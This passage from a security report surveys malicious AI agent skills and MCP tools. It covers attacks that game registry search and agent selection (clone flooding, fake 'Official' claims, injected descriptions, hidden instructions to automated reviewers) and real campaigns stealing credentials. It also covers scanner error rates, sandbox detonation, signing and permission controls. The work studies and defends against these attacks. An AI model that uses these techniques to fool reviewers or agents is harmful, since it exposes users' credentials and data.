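Altered skills with 579 downloads, the average Saha and colleagues estimated for ClawHub, outranked the baseline in 74% of cases. In comparisons with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, altered skills with no downloads won in 94% of cases at launch and 40% an hour later, presumably because the real skills had by then received their first downloads. A new malicious skill can therefore rely on wording alone for only a short time, unless the attacker can fake a few dozen downloads. Saha and colleagues calculated these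 ranks with their own version of the formula, so the live site could rank skills differently.

Badhe and Tiwari built SkillSec-Eval, a framework that separately tests each stage of the same route: admission to a registry, search, selection, execution and later updates. They collected 327 harmless skills from a public marketplace and sorted them into 15 groups of 20 to 25, such as cloud cost management and database optimisation. The skills within a group overlap, so a malicious one has to compete with realistic alternatives.

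Badhe and Tiwari used an embedding search to produce a shortlist of five skills for each of 440 queries. They counted an attack as successful if the shortlist included at least one malicious skill. They then added a filter between the search and the shortlist.

| Attack on the search | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the description with likely search words | 46.6% | 7.8% |
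| Hiding harmful behaviour in a description that fits the topic | 61.1% | 9.8% |
| Adding phrases aimed at particular queries | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Publishing 15 near-identical copies | 93.2% | 26.6% |

Publishing many copies was by far the most effective attack, and it requires no writing ability. Without the filter, the 15 clones took an average of 2.84 of the five places, which left the model only about two legitimate skills to consider. ClawHavoc used the same tactic. Koi's list includes more than 20 skills whose names start with `youtube-summarize`, each followed by a different random ending.

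The filter dropped a skill if its instructions were more than 85% similar to those of a skill already on the shortlist, if it used the network or ran other programs without disclosing this in its description, or if it requested permissions that the description did not justify. With this filter, the clones took an average of 0.27 places on the shortlist. Badhe and Tiwari do not report how many legitimate skills the filter removed. It could have removed many, because honest developers also publish adapted copies of each other's skills.

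### Selection by the model

Once a malicious skill is on the shortlist, a model has to choose it. In SkillSec-Eval, the model saw the user's request and each of the five candidates' descriptions and declared permissions, but not their instructions. SkillSec-Eval tested five ways of influencing the choice, then repeated the test with metadata validation, in which a program checks and cleans the descriptions before the model sees them.

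| Attack on the choice | Model chose the malicious skill | With metadata validation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recommendation, such as "Official Skill" | 45.6% | 8.7% |
| False claim, such as running only on the user's computer | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| Declaring fewer permissions than the skill needs | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary description that hides harmful behaviour | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection in the description | 4.7% | 3.7% |

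If the model had chosen at random, it would have picked the malicious skill 20% of the time. It picked the skill less often than that when the description was ordinary, perhaps because the legitimate skills suited the requests better. Prompt injection did even worse, so ordering the model to pick the skill may have made it less likely to do so. Praising the skill in its description worked much better. This makes defense harder, because a filter that looks for commands won't flag a claim that the skill is official.

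Metadata validation counters such claims by removing endorsements, marketing language and known injection phrases from a skill's description. It also checks the description against the skill's permissions and behaviour. The reported results probably overstate how well this works, since Badhe and Tiwari do not describe attackers who rewrote their descriptions to get around it.

A bigger problem is that the paper names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model that made the choices when describing the set-up, but names the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash in the results section. If the older model produced the figures, the 45.6% is a poor guide to how current agents behave. The ranking of the five attacks may still be informative, but it comes from only one model.

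Saha and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. They gave an agent two versions of the same skill, identical except for one sentence added to the description of one version. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, claimed that it was actively maintained or said that it was safe. Over 2,000 choices per model, the agent chose the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence had no effect. Every model chose the altered version more often than the original, and exaggeration and urging worked best.

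Choosing between two otherwise identical copies of a skill is artificial, but it is close to what happens when an attacker copies a popular skill and adds a boast.

Multiplying the success rates for search and selection does not give a reliable overall rate, because wording that helps a skill rank well in search may not help it get selected. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps together. The attacker downloads a public skill and rewrites only its metadata. Before publishing the result as a new skill, the attacker has a language model choose between it and several rivals with the same function, notes the tasks on which the model picks a rival, and revises the wording. An attack succeeds only if the malicious skill makes the shortlist and the agent then selects it.

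This worked in an average of 74.2% of cases across four collections of skills and two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. The average was still 63.3% with four kinds of defence. Even with the most effective one, a scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement, the attack succeeded in 38% to 69% of cases, depending on the collection and the agent.

In the comparison runs, two earlier attack methods succeeded in 25–30% of cases when there was no defence, although they were designed to do harm after a skill is selected, not to get it selected. This is probably because a copy of a suitable skill is also suitable, so the agent sometimes picks it without any persuasion. Wen and colleagues did not study what a malicious skill does after the agent selects it.

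### Later changes: the cloned skills on skills.sh

An attacker can avoid much of this competition by copying a popular skill, letting the harmless copy build a track record and then adding the attack. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents such a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, presented their findings at the Black Hat conference, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*.

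The attacker imitated the makers of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Copies of Paperclip's own skills spread most widely.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker set up a look-alike web domain and copied Paperclip's public code, including its skills |
| 5 July | skills.sh showed the first installs, while the skill files were still clean |
| 6 July | The attacker added malware to the program code around the skills |
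| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious installation guide in seven places |
| 13 and 20 July | The attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, and outsiders caught them within two hours and one hour |
| 30 July | The attacker made the malware run automatically when someone installed the copied program |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and code within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

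The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the installation guide, which the agent was supposed to open only if Paperclip was missing or not running. Several skills referred to one another, so a harmless-looking one could lead the agent to the guide. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install the program. The downloaded malware searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys.

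The same attacker used PyPI and a skill registry to spread similar malware. Outsiders caught the PyPI packages within hours, but the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days and appeared on their registry's trending list. PyPI has had longer to attract people and tools that watch new uploads. The packages also contained the malware itself, while the skill files contained only instructions to fetch it, which are harder to recognise. Two packages are too few to measure how much the registries differ in general.

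By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. This total covers many skills and could count the same person many times, if they installed several skills or installed one repeatedly. Zenity does not know how many people the attack reached. An install also does not mean the malware ran, since the agent first had to open the guide and follow it.

Most of these installs probably came after the skills had turned malicious, so most users probably received the malicious version from the start. On 11 July, the list of skills trending over the previous 24 hours showed 46,600 installs across six of these skills. Six days at that rate would add up to about 280,000. The malicious versions also benefited from the popularity that the clean ones had begun to build.

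TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still have to remove installed copies of malicious skills by hand. It also reports that Zenity found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, apparently intended for later attacks. Scanners have nothing to examine in these packages while they are empty.

### Air Security's test skill

In its June 2026 test, described earlier, Air Security changed what the agent read without changing the skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from public GitHub records. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to build a web page after a short interview about the user's brand. It relied on Stitch, a real design tool from Google.

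Its instructions told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as authoritative, install any missing software and handle the setup without bothering the user. This is reasonable advice for a new tool that changes often, but the documentation link led to a look-alike site owned by Air Security, not Google. A reviewer could have found the problem only by knowing or looking up Google's real address.

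Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the firm submitted the skill to a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. The firm later swapped in a page that got agents to collect the user's email address and, by design, nothing else. The firm itself counted the 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and it sells products against this kind of attack. However, the skill file is public, and Hoppe found it still available on 23 September, three months after the firm published its report.

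Honest authors can create the same opening by linking to a website that later closes. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that Air found 925 available skills that relied on dead links, registered the abandoned addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents. These figures come from Air, in which Sequoia has invested. An attacker who did the same would not have to upload a skill, get it ranked well or persuade a model to choose it, because the existing skills would already have users.

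According to SiliconANGLE, the skills that the firm's wider survey found to rely on untrusted outside sources had 6.7 million installations in total.

### Do skills resist changes after approval?

Noma argued that skills are safer than tool servers in this respect, because a skill is usually a static file that someone has to update by hand. The skills.sh campaign partly supports this, since a user who installed a clean copy on 5 July and never updated it would have kept clean instructions. The attack reached people who installed or updated later, and Zenity does not report how many early users updated.

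It made little difference to those later users that each installed copy was static. They saw a familiar listing with a growing number of installs, but some of those installs were of earlier files that no longer existed. A registry could make this harder to exploit by showing when a skill last changed and counting installs separately for each version.

Air Security's test is a much stronger objection to Noma's argument, because the agents received new instructions even though no installed file changed. The argument therefore holds only for a skill that contains everything it needs and does not update itself. If a skill reads a web page or downloads software, the user depends on whoever controls the address, much as they would with a remote tool server.

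A registry can also check updates as strictly as new submissions. SkillSec-Eval tested a check that verified the publisher, restricted which software the skill could bring in and measured how much the meaning of the instructions had changed since the previous version. It caught 92.5% of malicious updates. Most of those it missed made small changes to the instructions that didn't alter their meaning enough to trigger the check.

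The check also rejected 37% of harmless updates, often because a developer had reorganised the instructions. At that rate, a registry would need people to review many of the rejected updates, or developers would stop submitting improvements. The check would probably have had a good chance of flagging the Paperclip copies, whose new installation guide brought in outside software. It would not have examined Air Security's change, because nobody submitted an update.

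## How common are malicious skills and tools, and can inspection catch them?

A registry can justify rejecting some harmless uploads and updates only if enough of what it receives is malicious. Estimates of the malicious share of skills range from 0.16% to more than 18%, mainly because researchers counted different things in different places and at different times. In large general catalogues, the share is probably well below 1%. On ClawHub in early 2026, it was about 12%, almost entirely because of ClawHavoc. Inspection can catch most known malicious skills, but where malicious skills are rare, most alarms will be false.

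### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, such as a script that downloads a library without specifying the version. A malicious skill is one its author designed to do harm. A careless author and an attacker can write the same line of code, so a scanner that only reads the files often cannot distinguish a vulnerable skill from a malicious one.

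Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two public catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose projects had been deleted, which left 31,132. Their scanner, which combined fixed rules with language models, found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1% of these. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, so 26.1% is a fair estimate of the share of skills with at least one of these patterns.

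The 14 patterns include hidden instructions and credential theft, but also excessive permissions and libraries without a fixed version. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably distinguish malicious code from code that is negligent or merely risky. In a smaller sample they sorted by purpose, 67.4% of security-testing skills counted as vulnerable, partly because tools that test for attacks have to contain attacks themselves.

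They also found that 5.2% of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A second study, which shares several authors with the first, shows how weak that suggestion can be. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, returned to the same catalogues in January 2026 and collected 98,380 skills. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Fixed rules and a language model picked out 4,287 skills with suspicious code or instructions.
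2. The researchers ran each of the 4,287 in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 showed at least one sign of suspicious behaviour.
3. After manual review, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

Fewer than 4% of the skills that looked suspicious in the first step turned out to be malicious.

### Comparing the counts

The 0.16% is better read as a minimum, because the other 94,093 skills matched no suspicious pattern and so were never run. If one in 1,000 of those was malicious, the total would be about 251 and the share 0.26%. Each run also ended after 60 seconds, so it could miss a skill that acts later. However, a single actor published 54.1% of the confirmed cases, and without that actor the share would be 0.07%.

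Snyk's researchers examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces in early 2026. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads, or 1.9% of the skills if each payload came from a different one. It also reports that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue. *Technical Report* (2026) gives the same 13.4% figure and adds that at least eight of the confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub at publication.

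Snyk found a security issue of some kind in 36.8% of the 3,984 skills it sampled. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure together with "1,467 malicious payloads". But 1,467 is 36.8% of the sample, so it appears to be the number of skills with any security issue, which is about 19 times the number of confirmed malicious payloads.

Other security vendors have published counts with less detail about their methods. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that around 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February 2026 were malicious. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and judged about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious. The most recent count, in VirusTotal's *How Some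 Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), covers 35,878 skills submitted for scanning.

| Who counted | When | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 from two catalogues | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | First half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Snyk, in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Early 2026 | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
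| Koi | Early 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | First week of February 2026 | OpenClaw skills | Not stated | About 17% |
| VirusTotal | Published October 2026 | 35,878 submissions | 6,637 | 18.5% |

ClawHavoc accounts for most of the difference between Koi's count and the lowest counts. Without its 335 skills, ClawHub would have had six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the results for the larger catalogues. Bitdefender's figure comes from about the same time and covers the same kind of skill.

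ClawHub is more useful to an attacker than skills.rest or skillsmp.com because people upload skills to it so that others will install them. The other two mainly index public GitHub projects automatically, so they include many skills whose authors never tried to attract users.

People are more likely to submit a file to VirusTotal when they already distrust it, so the 18.5% from its sample is a poor guide to what a user would meet in a marketplace. The sample is more useful for studying what malicious skills look like.

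These percentages don't measure how many people a malicious skill reaches. In the skills.sh campaign, a single family of skills collected a very large number of installs.

### Poisoned tool definitions

There is less evidence about tools. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study of MCP servers that found 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% had tool poisoning. If every case of tool poisoning were a deliberate attack, poisoned servers would be more than 30 times as common as confirmed malicious skills.

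More likely, some of the 5.5% are false alarms. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless descriptions. Errors also add up across a server's tools. The 1,360 servers that Zhao and colleagues examined had an average of nine tools each, and a scanner that wrongly flags only 1% of descriptions would flag almost 9% of harmless servers with nine tools. The 5.5% is best treated as the share of servers with suspicious definitions until someone confirms how many of them do harm.

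### Rule-based scanning

A rule-based scanner compares a skill's files with a list of warning signs. The simplest rules match particular text, such as the address of a known malicious site or a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Others analyse a script's structure to work out what it can do. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that infers a skill's abilities from its code and flags any that exceed its declared permissions. A virus scanner can also calculate a file's hash and look it up in a database of known malware.

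Rules run quickly, take little compute, and give the same answer every time. An honest author can find out which line caused a rejection and change it. But that line may be harmless. For example, a script that reads an access key from the computer's settings could be stealing the key or using it to log in as the user intended.

Rules are also poor at detecting attacks written in ordinary language. In VirusTotal's sample, 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only written instructions. One skill for sales emails, for example, included an instruction to send a copy of every message to an outside address. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* quotes OpenClaw's developers as warning that such a skill "won't trigger a virus signature".

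VirusTotal found that only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%) hid these instructions from a person reading the file in a browser or editor. It recommends reviewing the raw file instead of the formatted page, and removing invisible characters before a scanner or model examines the file. A reviewer who does both still has to recognise harmful instructions that look routine.

Attackers can disguise a malicious skill without changing what it does. Ji and colleagues found that disguised skills evade most static scanners, which check a skill's files without running them.

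### Model-based review

In model-based review, a language model reads the skill and judges whether it is safe. VirusTotal (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash for this in its Code Insight service. The model reads SKILL.md, then the scripts and other files referenced there, and summarises what the skill does from a security perspective, regardless of its stated purpose.

A model that compares a skill's description with its instructions can catch attacks that contain no suspicious code. If `weekly-sales-report` is described as producing a page for regional managers, but its instructions send a copy elsewhere, the model can notice the mismatch. It may also flag a legitimate copy to the company's accountant, because the files do not show who owns the address.

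The reviewing model is also exposed to prompt injection, since it has to read text written by whoever submitted the skill. VirusTotal found a skill, supposedly for security audits, containing a note to automated reviewers that described the skill as safe. A registry can limit this risk by combining the model's verdict with checks that the text cannot influence, such as a hash lookup.

ClawHub combines several methods, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). It calculates each skill's hash and looks for it in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, Code Insight analyses the whole package. ClawHub then approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

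Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub also searches for known code patterns and signs of prompt injection, and has another model assess each skill. Tencent considers this effective against openly malicious commands like those in ClawHavoc. However, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. ClawHub removed them after Unit 42 reported them. These cases show that the system can miss attacks, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

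*MalSkillBench* (2026) gives a better idea of the error rates. It compares scanners on 3,944 malicious skills, 703 of them found in the wild, and 4,000 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
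| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

The scanners that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless ones, while those with few false alarms missed more than 70% of the malicious skills. A registry could reasonably block a skill automatically if VirusTotal flags it, but it would need a second check before acting on a flag from Sentry or Cisco.

### Combining rules and a model

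Badhe and Tiwari used six kinds of malicious submission to measure what a registry gains by combining the two methods. Three involved the integrity of the package: a missing signature, files changed after signing, and an old version with a genuine signature but a known flaw. The other three depended on meaning: unnecessary permissions, a harmless description that concealed malicious steps, and an embedded prompt injection.

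| Check at upload | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Language model only | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20.0% |

If the two methods' mistakes were independent, about 23% of malicious skills would get past both (0.529 × 0.429). The actual rate was much lower because the methods tend to fail on different attacks. For example, a model cannot verify a signature by reading the text, but it may notice a misleading description that a signature check would miss. The model evidently caused the false rejections, since the rules alone produced none.

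A real registry might not do as well. Half the attack types tested involved signatures or version records, but the SKILL.md format does not require a signature, so a registry would first have to get authors to sign their skills.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

A third method is to run the skill in isolation and observe its effects. Ji and colleagues' system, SkillDetonate, does this with an ordinary coding agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, in a container.

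1. The agent carries out the skill's instructions and runs its scripts.
2. If the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one containing access keys, the system supplies a marker in place of the real contents.
3. The system follows the marker through the conversation, files and programs. If a script reads the marker and writes a new file, the new file also counts as sensitive, even if the script has compressed or encrypted the data.
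4. If the skill creates new instructions while it is running, the agent carries those out too.
5. The system reports the skill if sensitive data goes to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

Suppose `totals.py` adds up the sales and also sends the user's saved passwords to an outsider. The system would give the script a marker instead of the passwords, then detect data derived from the marker leaving the container, however the author had written or disguised the theft.

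Tracking where data goes matters because harmless skills also read sensitive files and use the network. When Ji and colleagues turned this tracking off, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, while the share of attacks caught hardly changed.

SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of attacks on a synthetic benchmark, averaged over original and disguised versions, and falsely flagged 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87.3% of real malicious skills. Its advantage is mainly in detecting disguised attacks. The next table shows results for skills in their original form.

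| Method | Synthetic attacks caught | Real attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's static scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| A model asked whether the skill is malicious | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real, undisguised skills. This may be partly because a collection of known malicious skills contains only those that someone has already detected. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping static scanners as a lightweight first filter, but not relying on them to decide which skills to trust.

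The 87% also leaves out some difficult cases. Of 703 real malicious skills, Ji and colleagues tested only the 622 whose effects they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If the other 81 counted as misses, the rate for undisguised skills would fall from 87.6% to about 78%. Such a sandbox might not reproduce an attack like ClawHavoc, which relied on users installing a program themselves and had a Mac version that would not run on Linux.

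In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was no malicious behavior to observe. A cautious test agent can therefore make a skill look safer than it would be with a more obedient agent. Other attacks failed because they needed an account or a server that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs reached the time limit. A skill might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

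This method is not designed to detect every kind of harm. One skill in VirusTotal's sample retrieves health statistics but includes an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. No secret leaves the computer and no forbidden file changes, so a sandbox that watches only for those effects would not flag the skill. Someone would have to compare the answer with the real statistics to catch the false figure.

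### How many alarms are right

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends on the base rate, the share of all skills that are malicious. At the 0.16% rate from the January count, a registry of 100,000 skills would have 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones. The table applies the error rates above to these numbers. Because those rates come from studies that used different skills and definitions, the table is only an illustration and does not predict how any of these checks would perform in a real registry.

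| Check | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badhe and Tiwari's combined check | 147 | 19,968 | 0.7% |
| SkillDetonate, synthetic benchmark rate | 155 | 1,997 | 7% |
| VirusTotal, as in *MalSkillBench* | 35 | 100 | 26% |

For SkillDetonate, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is 155 / (155 + 1,997), or about 7%. Using its 87% detection rate for real skills lowers this only slightly, to 6.5%, because most of the flags are false alarms. Reducing false alarms would raise the share much more than catching the last few attacks.

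The false alarm rate is also the least certain number, because it comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, apparently of 50 harmless skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 tests were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 5.7%. The share of alarms that are correct would then range from about 27% at the lowest rate to about 3% at the highest.

The same checks produce a much larger share of correct alarms where malicious skills are common. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, the rate Koi found on ClawHub, about 87% of SkillDetonate's alarms would be correct, compared with about 38% of the combined check's. A registry could therefore apply stricter checks during a known campaign and relax them afterwards.

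A 7% chance that an alarm is right is too low to justify banning an author, but it is about 45 times the base rate, which is high enough to justify a closer look. If a person needs ten minutes to examine each flagged skill, SkillDetonate's 2,152 alarms would take about 360 hours, and the combined check's 20,115 would take more than 3,300. Liu, Chen and colleagues kept this work manageable by first applying rules that take little compute, then running a sandbox, and using human reviewers only at the end.

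An individual user can reasonably be more cautious than a registry. If another skill does the same job, the user loses little by avoiding a skill that has a warning, even though the warning is probably wrong.

### Signing, pinning and binding

Inspection covers only the version of a skill that was inspected, and a registry or author can change the skill afterwards. Signatures and pinning work for skills much as they do for tool definitions, and a registry can also bind a skill to its audit.

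| Method | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files | That the signer is honest, that nobody stole the key, or that this is the latest version |
| Pinning | The files match the version the user accepted | That the accepted version was safe |
| Binding to an audit | The files match the version the auditor approved | That the auditor was right, or that anything fetched later is safe |

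An attacker can exploit a valid signature by bringing back an old version of a skill. Suppose version 2 of `weekly-sales-report` fixes a dangerous flaw in version 1. Version 1 still has a genuine signature, so a client that checks only the signature would accept it. Badhe and Tiwari call this attack version rollback, and their registry check counters it by also verifying the order of versions.

Pinning a skill's version protects against short-lived malicious changes. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* describes how a developer could make a skill malicious for a day and then change it back before anyone notices. ClawHub's daily scans might miss a change that is made and reversed between two scans. A client that has pinned the earlier version would block the malicious one, but it would also block an urgent security fix until the user approves it.

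For a skill, the pin has to cover the whole folder. If it covered only SKILL.md, an attacker could add an address to `recipients.md` without changing the pinned hash. But pinning the whole folder means the sales team has to approve it again whenever a manager joins or leaves. A practical compromise is to keep the recipient list outside the skill, in a file that only the team can edit and that has its own approval step.

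Binding connects the auditor's verdict to the files that the agent loads. A registry could publish the hash of every version it has approved, and the client could check the files against that hash before each use. Ji and colleagues suggest a similar check after scanning, but note that it would stop self-updating skills from working and would not help if the scanner had already approved a disguised attack.

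Shen and colleagues built SIGIL, a complete system of this kind. Auditors stake tokens on their votes and can lose them if a later review overturns the decision. The registry records the approved files or their hash, along with the skill's permissions and audit report. When an agent needs the skill, a loader checks the files against this record and applies the approved permissions before any of the text reaches the model.

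In tests based on 1,079 real skills, SIGIL detected all local tampering, as a hash check should. Its accuracy was 95.1% for changes after approval and 97.6% for skills that were malicious from the start. The local check took less than half a millisecond, and the registry took 52 to 158 milliseconds to respond on average, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

SIGIL's guarantees depend on honest auditors holding most of the voting power and on every skill going through the loader. If a client lets the model open SKILL.md with an ordinary file tool, an agent could read a changed copy without any check, so the client would have to block that route.

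Air Security's test changed only an outside web page, so verifying that the loaded files matched the audited ones would not have stopped it. Hoppe describes review time and runtime as "two different moments", and a hash can confirm that content stayed the same between them only if that content is in the package.

Authors could reduce this gap by including a copy of the documentation in the skill's folder, where the hash would cover it. That works for a design guide, but not for a skill meant to read today's emails or current web pages. An auditor cannot approve that text in advance, so safety depends on what the client lets the agent do after reading it.

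## What can be restricted while a tool or skill is running?

If a scanner misses an attack, the client can still limit what the agent does next. Unlike written guardrails, most of the controls below work even if the model does not follow instructions. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Nothing, if the server lies | An honest server and a client that uses them |
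| Confirmation prompts | An action does not run until the user approves it | The user's attention |
| Permission manifests | Nothing alone, but they tell a sandbox what to allow | An accurate list |
| Sandboxes | A program cannot reach other files or addresses | Narrow limits and a sandbox without flaws |
| Taint tracking | Labelled data cannot go to a forbidden destination | Labels that survive copying and rewording |
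| Separate planning | Untrusted text cannot choose the agent's actions | A planner that reads only trusted text |

The order is rough. For example, taint tracking can catch thefts that a sandbox allows, but a sandbox enforces its limits more reliably.

### Annotations: hints and contracts

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. Model Context Protocol gives an example of how a client could use each one.

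| Annotation | Question it answers | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | False | Retry after a failure if true |
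| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that might delete things and exchange data with unknown parties. Many servers provide no annotations, however, and some clients do not apply the defaults strictly.

The protocol's maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a client's decisions, from contracts, which enforce limits. All four annotations are hints, because a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for developers who need a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

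Annotations are most useful when the server's operator has no reason to mislabel its tools, such as when a company runs its own server. The client could then block open-world tools in any session that has read private data. It would enforce this rule in code, but the rule would work only if the annotations were accurate. Few clients do much with annotations yet. In March 2026, none let users filter tools by them, and only about 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode, the nearest equivalent.

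A simpler limit is to leave out tools that the agent doesn't need. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, and that most clients give users no easy way to select a safe subset. An attacker who injects instructions can then try to misuse any of them, including deletion tools that the user never meant to enable.

### What `allowed-tools` allows

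Despite its name, the experimental `allowed-tools` field pre-approves the tools it lists but does not limit a skill to them. In Claude Code, every other tool stays available under the user's normal settings. If `weekly-sales-report` listed only `query_sales`, the model could still call `send_email`, although the client might ask the user first.

According to Anthropic, the permission ends when the user sends the next message, even though the skill's instructions stay in the context window. The user's deny rules override the permission. Claude Code also has a `disallowed-tools` field that removes tools for the same period. This field can help an honest author prevent mistakes, but a hostile author would leave it out, so users should rely on deny rules when they don't trust the skill.

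The protection around `allowed-tools` has weakened. In May 2026, Anthropic stated that the field in a project's skill took effect only after the user accepted the trust prompt for that folder. By October, its documentation stated that the field applies even if the user has never trusted the folder, including in automated runs. Anthropic advises users to check the field in a downloaded project before running Claude Code there. Organisations can make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

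A skill in Claude Code can also contain shell commands that the client runs before the model sees the instructions. The client checks these commands against the permission rules without prompting the user, but the `allowed-tools` field in the same skill file can grant the permission. An administrator can disable these commands for user, project and plugin skills.

### How carefully people read prompts

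Confirmation prompts are a stronger control than annotations because the action waits for the user's answer. But users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't show that users are careless.

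Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study, in which it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most developers. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing its product. The rate for developers at work could be well above 13.6%, but the decline over a session is a good reason not to rely on prompts that appear dozens of times a day.

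Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

An approval can also cover more than the user realises. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that MCP has no mechanism for limiting consent to particular arguments or withdrawing it later. If a client remembers the approval for a whole tool, a user who agreed to let the tool list files may also have approved deleting them. A client can prevent this by storing narrower approvals.

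### Replacing the user with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that checks each risky action. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text on a hostile web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decisions.

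In the controlled study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Its performance did not decline over long sessions.

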